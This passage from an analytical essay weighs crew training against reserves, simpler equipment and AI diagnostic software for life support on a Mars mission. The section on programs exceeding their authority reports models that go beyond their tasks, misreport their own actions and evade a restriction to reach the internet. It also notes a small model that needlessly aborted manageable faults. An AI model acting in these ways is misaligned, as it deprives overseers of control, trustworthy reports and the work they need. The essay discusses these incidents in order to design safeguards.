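| 90% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 20% | none | 0.8% |
| 99% | 80% | none | 0.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |

With the weaker software, a skilled crew that spoils one good repair in 50 is still much safer than an unskilled crew that leaves the software alone. With the better software, the same skilled crew is nearly three times as likely to die as the unskilled one. The harm cancels the benefit when the skilled crew spoils one good repair in 15 with the weaker software, or one in 165 with the better.

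It is unknown how often trained people would do this. The system-trained group at Hull sometimes intervened with little reason, so greater knowledge could raise m along with c. In Berlin, however, students with an aid were so accurate that they must rarely have rejected a correct diagnosis. A crew could require a second reading, or a second person's agreement, before anyone overrode a repair that appeared to be working. Training should include many cases in which the right decision is to do nothing.

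The value of a competent crew thus depends heavily on how reliable the software is, which engineers cannot measure well for rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails on fewer than one urgent anomaly in 100, they would need to see it resolve about 300 in a row. The station had 33 in twenty years. Engineers can run thousands of simulated faults, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of. Part of the reason to keep a crew competent is that software estimated to resolve 99 per cent of urgent anomalies may in fact resolve fewer.

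In the model, c, the crew's success rate, is also the same whichever anomalies the software leaves unresolved. Better software would presumably leave the hardest ones, which the crew would resolve less often. But people and programs can fail for different reasons. For example, someone who removes a panel can easily recognise damp behind it, which a program would miss without a sensor there.

### Reserves, backups and simpler machines

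Designers could instead make failures less dangerous. In the model, reducing the fatal share of unresolved anomalies from 20 to 5 per cent has the same effect as training the crew to fix 80 per cent of anomalies instead of 20. It also reduces the harm from mistaken interventions, which training might increase.

Stored supplies are the most direct way to do this. Supplying four people entirely from storage for three years would take about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen and 15.6 tonnes of water for drinking and food. Absorbing their carbon dioxide would take another 4.8 tonnes of lithium hydroxide if all of it reacted, since each kilogram of the gas uses up about 1.1 kg. But a 60-day reserve of all three would weigh only about 1.3 tonnes, before tanks and packaging. It would last 40 days longer than the longest interruption the Sun causes in contact with Earth, leaving time for more than a thousand exchanges.

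A large reserve of supplies gives the crew time to consult experts on Earth, which restores much of the help they lose through distance. For slow failures, it is a better use of resources than training astronauts to diagnose faults alone. The crew would still need to make the repair, because the reserve eventually runs out. A reserve would not help with a fire or a punctured hull, where the crew has only minutes to act.

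Backups also help until the weaknesses they share become the main cause of failure, as happened with the six Russian computers. Buckland and colleagues point out that measures meant to prevent anomalies can cause them, either because engineers implement the measures badly or because the measures make the spacecraft more complicated.

Simpler equipment has fewer anomalies, and halving their rate would roughly halve the risk in every row of the table. Simpler equipment is also easier to understand and repair, so a crew would need less practice. Buckland and colleagues recommend standard, interchangeable and accessible parts. With standard canisters, the Apollo 13 crew would not have needed to improvise an adapter.

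The simplest equipment, such as a lithium hydroxide canister, is reliable but tends to use up supplies. It makes most sense as a backup for a recycling machine, where its reliability is useful and its weight stays manageable.

### Software that diagnoses better than four people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the most serious alternative to crew training. Four people cannot match the knowledge of 80 specialists. A computer can store every drawing and test record, monitor thousands of sensors at once, and diagnose a fault just as well after a year without one. Software has already matched expert growers at setting the climate for a cucumber crop. If AI could diagnose failures better than a practised crew, each hour of practice would help less, and the crew would usually be wrong to override the AI.

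Language models have shown real ability to diagnose faults in recent tests. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) describes tests on a simulated underwater vehicle, which, like a spacecraft, may have to handle faults without outside help. Researchers shifted the vehicle's centre of gravity and asked several models what was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included the right cause among its top three in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the prompt, but ranked it first in only 43 to 75 per cent.

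A competent crew would be useful in the cases that make up the gap between those figures. A program that acted on its first answer would have been wrong in at least a quarter of the trials, but someone who could test three suggestions would usually have found the right one among them. Another program could run some of those tests instead of a person.

The best of the smaller models, which ran locally, ranked the cause among its top three candidates in 60 to 78 per cent of trials. Another small model chose to abort in every trial with a manageable fault, which a crew halfway to Mars could not do. The tests covered one kind of fault, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the results do not show how well the best software could perform by the time anyone leaves for Mars.

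*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes a language model trained on spacecraft data to locate faults in satellite power systems. It handled common types of fault, while the same model without the extra training performed poorly. This is encouraging for routine problems, but the failures that matter most for this argument are rare, and there are few examples of them to train on. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could explain their diagnoses in readable terms but often struggled to adjust their predictions over repeated cycles of faults.

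The reliability of AI agents has improved more slowly than their ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared models released over 24 months and found only small overall gains in reliability, with moderate gains on one set of tasks and almost none on another. Larger models were often less consistent. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between stated confidence and actual success, did not guarantee that a model could predict its own failures.

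Those tests date from February 2026 and did not involve life support, so their numbers do not transfer, but the distinction between ability and reliability still applies. A crew needs the same readings to produce the same diagnosis each time, and a warning when a problem is beyond the program's ability.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to suggest recovery actions in process plants, which still rely heavily on operators when a fault falls outside the programmed logic. A separate program tests each suggestion against fixed rules or a simulation before it takes effect. This would stop many dangerous actions, but a simulation that no longer matched ageing equipment could let a bad repair through or block a good one.

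### Programs that exceed their authority

A capable program may also do things that nobody authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits.

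That trade-off matters for life support, where a useful repair program would have to persist through several failed attempts. Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, during training, got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but training continued for about two and a half hours more.

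The incidents are only partly comparable to a spacecraft because they involved general-purpose models with access to powerful computer tools. A life-support program that could send only 20 approved commands would have far fewer ways to misbehave. Still, the incidents show that telling a program to stay within limits is not enough, so the limits have to be built into equipment that the program cannot change. A false report of the program's own actions would be especially harmful to a crew taking over from it, but the crew could check the report against independent sensors on valves and pumps.

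Lopez-Francos and colleagues separate gathering information from changing the spacecraft. In their design, software may ask the crew questions or send a robot to measure the air. Any action with serious consequences needs the crew's permission, except for emergency responses that people have approved in advance. A separate component checks each request, and a fixed program carries out the approved commands. The researchers ran a version of the 2015 ammonia alarm from start to finish with two robots and a simulated gas reading. They describe this as showing that the parts work together, and did not test whether the system improves diagnosis.

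The design keeps people in charge by requiring their permission, but this protects them only if they can judge what the software proposes. If they approve every proposal, the requirement does little except delay the software's actions.

### What astronauts and controllers want

Anderson (2026) invited 123 people to take a survey for *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. Those invited came from NASA's astronaut office and its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people began the survey in the summer of 2025, and 25 finished it. Only eight of the 27 had flown in space.

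None of the respondents wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously. Most preferred to share decisions with it or use it as a tool, and nearly all thought a person should always be able to override it. They accepted the least risk in life support, navigation and emergencies. In one scenario, 92 per cent wanted the software to be at least 99 per cent error-free, a level no one could demonstrate for rare failures.

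Respondents disagreed more in their written comments than the totals suggest. One thought that AI that confidently tells lies should never fly, because a human crewmate who did that would lose their place on the mission. Another would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. A third, who worked for an AI company, argued that the acceptable error rate depends on whether a person could catch the mistake in time. An engineer with experience of old shipboard machinery wanted people to stay involved so that their knowledge did not decline.

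The percentages are rough because there were so few volunteers. Anderson puts the margin of error at about 18 points, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured what people want, not what would keep them alive. A permanent override is reassuring, but in the model it could make a crew less safe if the software were very good and people used the override badly.

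*Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports trust scores from tests of Daphne-AT. The average was 30.7 for the 12 people in the laboratory and 26.0 for 16 HERA crew members working individually. The difference is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, so it does not show that training makes people more sceptical. When the HERA crews worked in groups, their average was 30.6.

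Flight controllers' opinions on AI authority are less clear, because Anderson did not survey them. McTigue et al. interviewed both controllers and astronauts, but asked what a crew would need on board to resolve anomalies. Bauer et al. interviewed 31 current or former members of mission control about coordinating with teams of varying independence. Controllers may well know best which diagnoses a program could make safely, since they make most diagnoses now.

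### Choosing how to maintain competence

Four methods could keep a crew in practice. They cost different amounts and maintain different skills.

| Method | Main cost | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher drills | 624 crew hours at one hour a week each, 1,872 at three | Mir simulation: fault handling held up | Routine checking still declined |
| Scheduled manual operation | Crew time and some risk to working equipment | Bainbridge's argument, with little direct testing | Mostly practises control, which lasts fairly well anyway |
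| Onboard simulator | Building it and keeping it accurate, plus crew time | Berlin: an early wrong diagnosis made students more careful | Contains only faults that someone has imagined |
| Explanatory displays | Design work, with little extra crew time | Laboratory tests: readings that are easy to check help operators | People can look without taking anything in |

The case for scheduled manual operation is weakest for critical machines, because it exposes working equipment to mistakes to preserve a skill that seems to fade slowly. It suits salad crops better, because an error there does little harm.

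Better displays are worth having because they take hardly any of the crew's time and help during real failures as well as practice. But the Berlin experiments showed that such displays cannot guarantee that anyone will notice a contradiction. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022) measured how an assistant's explanations affected trust, awareness, performance and workload. None of these measures shows what people could do if the assistant stopped working.

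A simulator has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It can hide a fault in an hour of normal readings, give wrong advice, or give correct advice that the crew should not override, all without affecting the real air supply. Crews can also rehearse on it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2025), a study of 24 people, compared doing an assembly task directly with a remotely controlled rover and practising it first on a virtual copy. A crew with a 60-day reserve could rehearse a delicate repair in the same way. But preparing for a known task is easier than staying ready for an unknown one, so success at a rehearsed repair would not prove that the crew was ready for an unexpected one.

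The evidence favours short simulator drills with unannounced faults, displays that show the readings behind each diagnosis, and manual work where mistakes do little harm. Nobody has compared these methods over a year, so dividing the hours among them is a matter of judgement. In an Austrian Space Forum experiment described in *Staying Alive* (OeWF, 2024), crew members in a simulated Mars mission did a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with mission support delayed by ten minutes, or with both. A longer version could compare the methods by giving crews different kinds of practice for several months and then having them handle an unrehearsed fault alone.
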